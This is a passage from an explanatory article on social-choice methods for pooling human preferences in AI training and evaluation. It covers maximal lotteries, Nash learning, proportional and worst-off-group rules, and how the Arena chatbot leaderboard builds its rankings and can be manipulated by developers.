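The first term is an overall average, i_u is how generous the person is with ratings, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term captures the main division among raters. People who usually agree with each other get similar values of f_u, and a note that appeals to one side gets an f_n with the same sign as that side's f_u. X decides whether to show a note mainly by its i_n, so support that a person's side already explains has little effect on the decision. The fit finds the two sides from past ratings alone, so X doesn't need to ask anyone about their politics.

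Suppose 90% of raters are on one side and 10% on the other, and the fit places the two sides at equal distances from zero. If everyone on the larger side finds a note helpful and no one on the smaller side does, the last term accounts for the whole difference between the two sides. The note's helpfulness is then about the same as if half of each side had found it helpful. Tournesol would give a video with the same support a high score, because only 10% of raters object.

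If 30% of the people on each side object instead, the results are reversed. Community Notes rates the note as fairly helpful, because support for it is equally strong on both sides. Tournesol's quantile gives the video a low score, because more than a fifth of the raters object and the score doesn't depend on which side they are on.

Ranking by agreement between camps, often called bridging, may also concentrate attention on fewer people. A blog post, *signal boost autumn 2025* (2025), summarises simulations of social media feeds in which bridging distributed followers and reposts most unequally, though only slightly more so than the baseline feed. Chronological feeds distributed them most equally.

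## Aggregation rules that do not reduce everyone to one score

Tournesol and Community Notes handle disagreement differently, but both give each item one score. A chatbot can instead vary its answer from one conversation to the next, offer several answers at once, or answer different people differently.

The choice of rule matters a lot in the 55–45 population, where 55% of raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 45% rank B ≻ C ≻ A. The table compares three rules, again assuming that people value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0.

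| Rule | Answer given | Value to the 55% | Value to the 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Always B | 1 | 2 | 1.45 |
| Maximal lottery | Always A | 2 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Proportional to first choices | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 1.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |

Every rule leaves someone with a reasonable complaint. Under BT, the 55% can object that a majority prefers A to B, and that B came first only because the comparisons included C, which nobody ranks first. Under the maximal lottery, the 45% get their last choice every time, although nobody ranks B last. Their complaint is more serious than the majority's if the values in the table are right, because switching from A to B lowers the value for each member of the majority by 1 and raises it for each member of the minority by 2. Under the proportional rule, the 45% still get their last choice in more than half of conversations, and the 55% don't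 get their favourite in almost half, even though they won the vote.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a random choice among options that no other option or mixture beats on average in majority comparisons. Let the margin of x over y be

M(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x).

A lottery that picks option x with probability p(x) is maximal if Σ_x p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y. At least one such lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always picks it, whether it wins its pairwise comparisons 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

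The lottery becomes random when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 35% rank B ≻ C ≻ A and 25% rank C ≻ A ≻ B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The BT model ranks B first because its win rates add up to 1.10, compared with 1.05 for A and 0.85 for C. But most raters prefer A to B, and whichever single answer the chatbot gave, a majority would prefer another.

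In a three-way cycle, each option's probability in the maximal lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's margin over C is 50 points, C's over A is 20 and A's over B is 30, so the lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against a rival that always answers B, it wins

0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 50%

of comparisons, counting half for a tie when both give B. The result is also 50% against A and against C.

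The lottery does not represent people in proportion to their numbers. B is the first choice of 35% of raters but has the lowest probability. Maximal lotteries also fail monotonicity, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). For example, if 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, the lottery picks A 57% of the time. If another 10% of raters then move A above B and change nothing else, A's probability falls to 44%. This happens because the change weakens B, the only option that beats C, and C beats A.

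Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras (1965) and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn (1984). They add that exact copies of an answer do not affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

Choosing at random is reasonable for two openings to a story, but not for the dose of a medicine, where raters who disagree are probably not expressing different tastes. Chatbots already vary their answers by picking words partly at random, but a rule that randomises the substance of an answer needs limits on the questions it applies to.

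### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same idea to whole language models. Two models play a game in which each answers the same prompts, and a model's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers its answer. Training aims for the model π whose worst result against any opponent π′ is as good as possible:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

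This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

A chatbot can produce too many answers to calculate the lottery directly, so developers approximate it through self-play. The chatbot writes an answer, an opponent built from its current or past versions writes another, and a model of human preferences estimates which one raters would prefer. Training then makes the winning answer more likely. Because the preference model compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one, it can represent cycles. In the 2023 method, called Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current chatbot and the one training started from.

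The drift penalty works as in ordinary RLHF: each player's payoff falls by τ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and no others, the odds of A over B at the equilibrium are

e^((P(A ≻ B) − 1/2) / τ).

With a 55–45 split, a τ of 0.1 makes the chatbot give A 62% of the time, and a τ of 0.01 makes it give A 99% of the time. The penalty therefore preserves some variety, but the amount depends on τ, which the developer chooses. If the starting model hardly ever gives B, the trained one will hardly ever give it either.

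The original experiments trained models to summarise text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simple form of self-play, equivalent to an online version of IPO, can be unstable. It proposes a more stable method, Nash Prox, and uses it to train language models. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) write that related self-play methods have performed strongly at large scale.

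These successes do not show that minorities fare better. Kim and colleagues compared Nash learning with RLHF on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Nash learning's recommendation beat a randomly picked film in 77.1% of comparisons, and RLHF's did so in 77.8%. This measure favours RLHF, since a film's win rate against random opponents is its Borda score. But under both methods, at least one film that was somebody's favourite was never recommended.

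### Answers in proportion to first choices

The simplest proportional rule picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite answer. Social choice theorists call it random dictatorship. It needs to know everyone's first choice, which, as noted earlier, pairwise comparisons do not always reveal. Kim and colleagues give this pair of populations:

- A third of raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, a third rank B ≻ A ≻ C, and a third rank C ≻ A ≻ B.
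- Two thirds rank A ≻ B ≻ C, and one third rank C ≻ B ≻ A.

In both groups, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. But B is the favourite of a third of raters in the first group and of nobody in the second.

Kim and colleagues work with upper limits instead. Anyone whose favourite is option i prefers it to every other option, so the share of people who rank i first can't be larger than i's worst win rate,

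u_i = the smallest value of P(i ≻ j) over all other options j.

The rule picks each option with probability proportional to u_i. In the 55–45 population, u is 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C, so the rule gives exactly the proportional result in the table. In both of the populations above, u is 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the rule picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. This gives A's supporters too much probability in one population and too little in the other.

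The paper sets four requirements for an aggregation rule. The rule should be monotone and respect unanimous preferences. It should give each option a probability that is at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of raters who rank that option first. It should also limit how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by lying. The paper proves that its own rule meets all four requirements, whereas Borda's rule and maximal lotteries fail the last two.

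The guaranteed fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the u_i, so a developer can calculate it from the comparisons. It is 3/4 for the two populations above. But no rule that uses only comparisons can guarantee a fraction greater than 2/M in every case, where M is the number of options. With 20 films, that limit is a tenth of a proportional share.

The proportional rule's limit on lying is more useful, because neither camp can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences. Under BT, the 55% could make A win by pretending to rank C above B, which would cut B's summed win rates from 1.45 to 0.90, below A's 1.10.

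A developer who wants to favour majorities more can multiply each probability by e^(βu_i) and rescale. At β = 0 the rule is proportional, and as β grows it approaches a rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. No rule can do both, because always picking the Condorcet winner leaves no probability for other people's favourites.

In the film test, the proportional rule gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, but its win rate against a random film was only 59.9%. The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared the results with those of direct preference optimisation (DPO). One task asked for a favourite colour, with 1,000 simulated raters. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the comparisons for simulated groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. In the table, "smallest share" is the fraction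 of its proportional share that the worst-represented group received, and the win rates are against the untrained model.

| Task | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: smallest share | DPO: win rate | DPO: smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 62% | 9% | 86% | 0% |
| Expertise | 76% | 14% | 77% | 13% |
| Style | 84% | 50% | 85% | 38% |

The rule clearly improved representation for style, but it made little difference for expertise. GPT-4.1 labeled which group each answer suited, and its mistakes may have made the results less clear. Training with this method takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO.

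A further problem with proportional answers is that they are drawn at random, regardless of which answer the user prefers. In the 55–45 population, the chance that a user receives their favourite is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. Always answering A would give 55% of users their favourite. The proportional rule represents the minority in the chatbot's output as a whole, but slightly fewer users get the answer they want most.

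Proportionality also makes harmful minority views a bigger problem. If 2% of raters most like answers that insult the user, a model that follows a proportional rule will insult about one user in 50, and nearly all of those users would hate it. The rule can't distinguish harmless minority tastes from malicious ones, so a developer has to exclude unacceptable answers before applying it. This gives the developer more power over the result than any rater.

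### Several reward models that reproduce the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps several reward functions instead of merging them. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. For a pair of answers, the ensemble's prediction is the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if its predictions match the share of raters who prefer the first answer in each pair. Its error is the average squared difference between the two.

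A single reward function does badly on this measure. On a pair that splits raters 55–45, the best it can do is match the majority's ranking, which gives a squared error of 0.45², or about 0.20. Two equally weighted functions that rank the pair in opposite orders give a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025.

Many ensembles fit the same data because the method does not use the raters' identities. An ensemble of three equal camps and an ensemble of two camps weighted 2 to 1 are each perfectly calibrated for both of the populations that Kim and colleagues constructed. A chatbot would favour A a third of the time if it followed the first ensemble and two thirds of the time if it followed the second. The members of an ensemble are therefore coherent points of view that could explain the votes, but they need not correspond to real groups of people.

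Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every true share is known, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small, because the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In practice, they add one reward model at a time, train it on the remaining error, and adjust the weights. In their experiments, these ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function.

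They also consider harmful or extreme members. They score each function by how often it disagrees with a random rater on a random pair, and prove that removing extreme outliers does limited damage to calibration. The guarantee is loose, though. Suppose an ensemble's typical error is 5 percentage points and even the best single function disagrees with raters 25% of the time. At one of the settings the theorem allows, a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees more than 95% of the time. Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm, since it can be higher for an unusual but harmless taste in poetry than for a widespread and harmful prejudice.

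After training one chatbot for each reward function, the developer still has to decide how to use them:

- The system can show answers from all of them, or combine the answers into one statement.
- It can pick the chatbot that best matches a preference the user has stated.
- It can pick one at random according to the weights.

In the 55–45 population, picking at random from the ensemble gives A 55% of the time, as the proportional rule does, and has the same drawbacks. Matching users to chatbots could give everyone their favourite. The ensemble represents the disagreement, but how it is deployed determines whose preferences are followed. One reason to keep the ensemble small is that storing and running several models is expensive. Another is that Halpern and colleagues want to avoid echo chambers, in which each person hears only their own opinions.

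### Offering several answers at once

If a chatbot shows both A and B, everyone in the 55–45 population gets their favourite. Cai and Zheng study the general case, in which a chatbot gives k answers and the user's favourite among them is compared with a rival's single answer. Ties count as wins for the chatbot with k answers. Cai and Zheng prove that a suitably trained chatbot can win at least k/(k + 1) of these comparisons against any such rival, and that no method can guarantee more. The guarantee is 67% for two answers, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

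Drawing more answers from a chatbot trained by Nash learning may not help at all. In the 55–45 population, such a chatbot without a drift penalty would give A every time, so even after a hundred draws, 45% of users would still prefer B.

Cai and Zheng propose a game with k + 1 players instead of two. Each player gives one answer and wins if a random user strictly prefers it to all the others. At the equilibrium they use, everyone plays the same strategy, so no player can win more than 1/(k + 1) of the time, and no player could do better by switching. The k answers of the remaining players must therefore satisfy the user at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

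When the 55–45 population is given two answers, an equilibrium strategy is to draw each independently, choosing A with probability 52.5% and B with 47.5%. The two draws win or tie at least 88% of comparisons, well above the guaranteed 67%. But they include both A and B only half the time, whereas deliberately giving one of each would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because developers can train an ordinary chatbot to make them, while training one to write good sets of answers is much harder.

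The guarantee has limits for small groups, because when a chatbot gives four answers, an answer favoured by fewer than a fifth of users may never appear. Training for variety can also make a single answer worse. A chatbot trained to give four answers guarantees a win rate of only 20% if it shows just one, while Nash learning guarantees 50%.

Cai and Zheng have not yet tested the method on language models. They also assume that users pick their favourite answer, although few people want to read nine essays before choosing one. An automatic selector could choose for them, but its mistakes would undo some of the benefit. Offering several answers works much better for requests such as recipes or titles than for tasks such as sending an email, which the chatbot can do only once.

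### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to judge a chatbot by how well it serves the group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) helped introduce this idea to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They proved that a chatbot trained on a single reward must serve a group less well than the group could have been served, and that the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In one test on film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The chatbot trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not make them concise.

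MaxMin-RLHF uses expectation-maximisation to learn a reward function for each group of raters, then trains the chatbot to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. In tests on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both now old and small models, this worked better than training on a single reward function.

With the values in the table at the start of this section, this rule gives A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, so both groups get an average of 4/3. Like the minimum-regret rule, it does not depend on group sizes but is sensitive to the scale of each group's rewards, and one comparison per rater is too few to identify the groups.

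*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, published in October 2026, assumes that the developer names the groups in advance. Groups may overlap, so one person can belong to "under 30", "parents" and "everyone". The chatbot knows which groups each user belongs to and can answer accordingly. Each group's benchmark is the average utility it would get from its own best fixed lottery. Measured by the worst-case distortion described earlier, the paper's method, GLHF, comes as close to that benchmark for every group at once as Nash learning does for the whole population.

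This is easy if groups do not overlap, because the developer can train a separate lottery for each. If groups overlap, a user who belongs to several may need a single answer that serves them all. GLHF keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. Each new comparison updates every group the rater belongs to, so one comparison per person is enough. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

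The guarantee is much better when a group's members broadly agree. If they share a favourite answer and training can move the model far enough to give it, the distortion approaches 1, so the group loses almost nothing. Earlier methods minimised the largest training loss of any group, which can leave a group with a smaller loss far from the best result it could have had.

The main experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers simulated one comparison per person and formed six groups based on characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. The method was not given the ratings, which were used to measure how well each group fared. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF, a loss of roughly 7% of its achievable utility, and 1.28 under Nash learning, a loss of roughly 22%. Serving a random coffee gave 1.12. Nash learning served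 the whole population better on average than a random coffee did, but it left several groups worse off.

A second test used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to play sixteen kinds of people rating six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random answer. Random choice did badly partly because two of the six explanations were false. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a sample of the ratings, and deliberately included some with unusual tastes. This probably made grouping look more beneficial than it would with groups chosen without seeing any ratings.

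Naming groups has drawbacks. The chatbot needs personal details about its users, and someone whose tastes differ from those of their groups will get answers meant for other people. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups that nobody thinks to name. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot could learn to mention the grant to students from low-income families, but only if the developer had listed them as a group and could tell which users belonged to it.

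## Public rankings of language models built from users' votes

Arena is a website where people compare chatbots, and its leaderboard is probably the best-known use of the Bradley-Terry model. Developers advertise their places on it. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind introduced a Gemini model in May 2025 by announcing that it had come first in all of the site's rankings. Everyone sees the same list, although people use chatbots for very different purposes.

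The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, as McKay reports in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In January 2026, the company shortened its name to Arena.

### From votes to a ranking

A user types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after that do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, calls each comparison a battle.

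Some models appear in more battles than others. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site may draw new and leading models more often. To compensate, it gives less weight to battles between pairs that it draws often. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, write the fitted scores as those that maximise

Σ_t [1 / P(x_t, y_t)] × log σ(s_x_t − s_y_t),

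where x_t is the winner of battle t, y_t is the loser, and P(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the site draws that pair. If one pair has 400 votes and another has 100 because the site draws the first four times as often, the two pairs count equally. The Borda theorem then applies with equal frequencies, so the fit ranks models by their average win rate against all the others. The weighting makes the scores less precise, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) reports wider confidence intervals as a result.

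Arena says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the probability of drawing each pair of models. That can be true only for pairs that it actually draws. A model released this month presumably never meets one that the site retired in 2024, so comparing their scores relies on the BT formula, which may not hold if voters disagree. Reweighting also does not correct for the choice of models on the list, each of which is an opponent in every other model's average.

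Arena converts its scores to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first for text with 1,527 points, and the model in 15th place had 1,493. A 34-point lead corresponds to winning 55% of battles, so small changes in the method or the voters can easily rearrange the top places.

The fit also includes terms for influences that Arena wants to remove from the scores. One set adjusts for an answer's style, such as its length. In May 2026, Arena added a correction for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in some battles (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Few people would object to that correction, but adjusting for style is more debatable, because a voter who really prefers long answers loses some influence when the fit treats length as a distortion.

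Arena also gives each model a range of possible ranks, based on the overlaps between confidence intervals. These ranges show how uncertain the scores are, not how much voters disagree.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena's text leaderboard drew on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models on 22 November 2026. By June, Arena had collected over 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, which also cover images, video and code, and had more than 10 million monthly users. In January, LMArena (2026) said its users came from 150 countries.

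The company describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, without saying how many belong to each group. According to ZDNet Korea, the site's developers expected voters to be mainly enthusiasts and researchers, and warned that this would bias the results. People choose whether to take part and can vote as often as they like, so someone who votes every day has about thirty times the influence of someone who votes once a month.

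Voters also write the prompts. Arena classes 3,086,586 of the text votes, about a third, under software and IT services. Only 5.5% of prompts met Arena's standard for expert-level questions when it introduced that category in November 2025. A model may win 60% of its battles because 60% of people prefer its style or because it is better at 60% of the tasks, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

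Changes to how Arena collects votes can alter this mix. Since March 2026, the site has turned a tenth of ordinary chats with a single model into battles, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. Arena says these battles involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. Counting these votes gives more influence to people who come to the site to get work done with one model.

In September 2025, the company also began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, because it considered their choices arbitrary. Like the reliability weights described earlier, such a filter has to avoid penalizing people who vote carefully but have unusual tastes.

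In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores new models before anyone has voted on them. A reward model trained on millions of past votes supplies votes until enough human ones arrive. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, the AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the later ranking from human votes. This is good evidence that AutoEval predicts the pooled result, but it doesn't predict how users' preferences differ. The reward model gives each answer a single score, although Arena acknowledges that different users value different qualities.

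### Two populations with the same ranking

Haghtalab and colleagues use six models, a to f, and two populations to show what such a leaderboard can hide. The divided population has two camps with opposite rankings, while the mixed population has ten equally common rankings.

| Population | Share with each ranking | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | a b c d e f |
| Divided | 40% | f e d c b a |
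| Mixed | 10% | a b c f d e; c b d f e a; c d a f b e; a e b f d c; b e d f a c; a d e f c b; a d e f b c; b c e f a d; b c e f d a; a c d f e b |

In both populations, for each of the 15 pairs, exactly 60% of people prefer the letter that comes earlier in the alphabet. The average win rates fall from 60% for a to 40% for f, so the BT model gives the same ranking, a b c d e f, in both.

Suppose that people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the mixed population, everyone finds their favourite, because a is the first choice of 50%, b of 30% and c of 20%. In the divided population, 40% of people try only the three models they like least, and their favourite, f, is ranked last. Model f is also last in the mixed population, but there it is everybody's fourth choice.

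### Local stability

To prevent large groups from being shut out, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a condition called local stability from research on electing committees. A list W of k models is locally stable if, for every model m that is not on it,

(share of people who prefer m to every model in W) ≤ 1/k.

The idea behind the condition is that a list of k models should give a place to any group that makes up more than 1/k of users and agrees on a model missing from the list. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models meet the condition for every k.

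The Bradley-Terry ranking of the divided population is not stable at the cut-off k = 3, because 40% of people prefer f to all of a, b and c, and the limit is one third. Moving f up to third place, to give a b f c d e, makes the ranking stable at every cut-off and keeps the majority's two favourites at the top.

Local stability does not restrict which answer ranks first, since the limit at k = 1 is 100%. In the 55–45 population from earlier sections, any of the three answers could rank first. Local stability also gives small groups little protection. A group of 10% is not guaranteed any of the top ten places.

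No one can check local stability from win rates alone, because the divided and mixed populations have the same win rates. Checking it requires several comparisons from each person, as does detecting hidden groups of raters.

The researchers' method builds a list of models in rounds. It starts with a sample of users and picks a set of models, about half the length of the final list, that leaves as few users as possible poorly served. Users whom the set serves well enough then drop out. The next round picks a set about half as large for the remaining users, and so on until the list is full. To judge whether a set serves a user well enough, the method compares the user's favourite model in it with their favourites in other sets of the same size. Those other sets come from a lottery designed so that no model left out of a set appeals to too many users.

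The method produces a ranking by making lists that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 models and so on) and joining them end to end, leaving out repeats. A simpler version adds one model per round, chosen to suit the users whom the earlier choices serve poorly. This version has no strong guarantee, but it did slightly better in the experiments.

The guarantee for the main version is very loose. The share of people who prefer a missing model can be as high as about 16/k for a single list and 64/k for a ranking, instead of 1/k. Since no share can exceed 100%, the guarantee for rankings rules nothing out within the top 64 places. The case for the method therefore depends on how it performs in tests.

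### Testing the rankings on simulated users

For their main test, Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 models that ranked highest in a public Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes, and the 20 largest categories of prompt. They fitted a BT ranking to each category and simulated users whose rankings were random variations on it. Each category's share of the users matched its share of the votes. A setting, φ, controlled how much users within a category differed. At φ = 0.1, a user's ranking became ten times less likely with each pair of models it ordered differently from the category's ranking. At φ = 0.9, each such pair made it only slightly less likely.

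The overall BT ranking violated local stability in its top four and top five at φ = 0.1, and in its top five at φ = 0.5. It had no violations at φ = 0.9 because tastes were too varied for any large group to agree on a model left out of the top ranks. Both versions of the new method produced locally stable rankings at every cut-off and setting.

The published rankings suggest why BT failed. The two largest categories, with 17% and 13% of the users, both ranked a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but the overall BT ranking put it sixth. At φ = 0.1, well over a quarter of users would therefore have preferred it to all of the top four, where the limit is 25%, and to all of the top five, where the limit is 20%.

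These users probably lost little, because the second choices of the two categories, the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, took the first two places in the BT ranking. Local stability depends on how many people would prefer a missing model, but not on how strongly. The violation in this test was thus much milder than in the divided population, where the minority got its three worst options.

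The simulated users were also simpler than real ones. Each always voted according to a single fixed ranking, whereas a real person may prefer one model for writing computer code and another for writing poems. The groups in the test were really groups of prompts, so the test doesn't measure how much people who ask similar questions disagree.

Another obstacle is that the method must choose each person's comparisons based on their earlier answers. Arena draws pairs without regard to who is voting, so the researchers could not run the method on its existing votes. A site using the method would also need good protection against fake accounts, since anyone who controlled more than 1/k of the users could claim a place in the top k.

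### A separate ranking for each kind of prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that Frick and colleagues proposed in 2025, drops the single list. As Haghtalab and colleagues describe it, it makes the BT scores depend on the prompt. For a prompt z, the formula becomes

P(i ≻ j | z) = σ(s_i(z) − s_j(z)).

A programmer and a poet then get different rankings, each based on votes about requests like their own. This would have worked well for the simulated users above, who differed mainly by category, because each group would have seen its own favourites at the top instead of one of them somewhere in a shared top five.

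Ranking models separately for each prompt helps less when people want different things from the same prompt. If 60% of those who ask for medical information want a short answer and 40% want a thorough one, the ranking for that prompt still merges the two groups. A locally stable list would include a model that the 40% favoured, whatever the reason for the disagreement. The two methods could be combined by making a stable list for each kind of prompt, but each list would then be based on fewer votes.

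Arena publishes rankings by subject, including eight for occupational fields such as law, medicine and software. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall text ranking by 7 points but the software ranking by only 1.

### Private testing by developers

In 2025, researchers argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the complaints: developers had unequal access to data and to testing before release, some models appeared in more battles than others, and the site retired models without announcing it. The critics counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They objected that a developer could test many versions and publish only the best score.

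Picking the best of several versions' scores exaggerates a model's quality, even if the versions are identical. If a developer tests ten identical versions and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average.

In its reply, Arena accepted that this happens but said that the critics had greatly overstated it. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. It said the critics' figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It also said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. Arena rejected a claim that training on its data could improve performance by 112%, because the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts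 and an AI judge instead of the site's voters.

In November 2026, even 11 points would have raised the text model in 13th place to the score of the one in fifth. Arena now labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. This addresses scores that were high by luck. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw those they don't want to release.

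Private testing also has an effect that new votes do not remove. If a developer releases the version that Arena's voters actually prefer, its high score will last. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. But it also lets a self-selected group of voters influence which model everyone else gets. A developer with the resources to test twenty versions can match those voters' tastes more closely than one that tests two.

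Arena also shares conversations with companies whose unreleased models it tests. An earlier version of its rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, allowed them samples of up to 20% of the votes. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers.

### Adding models to help another model

Fleisig and colleagues show that a developer could also gain through "strategic nomination", which means influencing which other models are on the list. As with adding near-duplicate chatbot answers, each extra model raises A relative to B if A beats it more easily than B does.

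In a test on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models, adding copies of a well-chosen model could raise another by as many as 15 places, though most gains were between one and seven. The models that were easiest to move had several rivals just above them with nearly the same score. Some such shifts may happen without manipulation. Including or leaving out one family of models moved others by up to four places, although removing the same number of random battles produced part of this movement.

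The researchers did not try to manipulate the live site. Its text leaderboard has about ninety times as many votes as their dataset, and they found the manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Arena's newer and more specialised leaderboards are smaller and so probably easier to influence.

Their proposed remedy is based on a variant of Borda's rule that Nauru uses in its elections. A voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Rising from fifth to fourth place on a ballot is worth as much as rising from second to first under Borda's rule, but only a tenth as much under this harmonic rule, so filling the lower places with extra candidates has less effect on the result.

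Arena's voters do not rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues adapted the rule. They rank the models by their head-to-head results and give wins by the model in place r a weight of

w = (1 − β) + β/r.

At β = 0 this is the ordinary BT fit, and a larger β gives more weight to wins by models near the top. In the test, the remedy cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly. It prevents the most extreme manipulation but does not make small gains harder.

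The adapted version also loses the original's useful ability to distinguish the divided population from the mixed one. If everyone submitted a full ranking, the harmonic rule would put f second in the divided population, with an average of 0.50 points to a's 0.67 and b's 0.38, but last in the mixed population. It would thus give the 40% their favourite only in the divided population, where they need it. The adapted version uses only the pooled results, which are identical in the two populations, so it must rank the models the same way in both.

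People can manipulate a ranking even if they vote honestly and add no extra models. Fleisig and colleagues found that someone could raise a model by up to 15 places by submitting many prompts of a kind it handles well, such as prompts in a particular language. They suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group the same weight. This would limit the effect of submitting many similar prompts, but it would also change how much influence users have when they aren't trying to manipulate the ranking. If Arena gave its eight occupational fields equal weight, software would count for an eighth of the ranking instead of about a third, and each vote on a legal or medical question would probably count for more than a vote on code.

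## Who is asked, how each is weighted, and what makes the result democratic

Arena's voters choose to take part, but a company that trains a chatbot more often hires its raters, and the mix it hires can decide which answer wins. Suppose 80% of people in group X prefer answer A to answer B, but only 20% of people in group Y do. If 70% of the raters come from X, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons. If X makes up only 40% of the population, A would get 44% in a vote of the whole population. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not correct the difference.

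### Reweighting the raters

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here each rater from X gets a weight of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and each rater from Y gets 0.6/0.3, or 2. A's weighted share is then 44%.

This weighting makes the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. If w_u is rater u's weight, the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample of (Σ w_u)² / Σ w_u² people. For 1,000 raters in the example, that is 700. If only 1% of the raters came from Y, each of them would need a weight of 60, and the 1,000 raters would be about as informative as an unweighted sample of 28.

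Other problems remain however many people the developer hires. Reweighting can't represent a group that has no raters, such as people who can't read the language of the task. The developer also has to know which groups matter and who belongs to them. And the members of Y who sign up for rating work may be unlike the rest of Y. If 40% of these raters prefer A, compared with 20% of Y as a whole, the reweighted share is 56%. A still wins, even though most of the population doesn't prefer it and the weighted pool has the same proportion of each group as the population.

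Whoever collects the comparisons must choose a population, which could be a chatbot's users, the citizens of one country, or everyone the chatbot's answers affect. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes a public-input project discussed below, recommends defining the relevant public explicitly so that nobody mistakes one public's values for universal ones.

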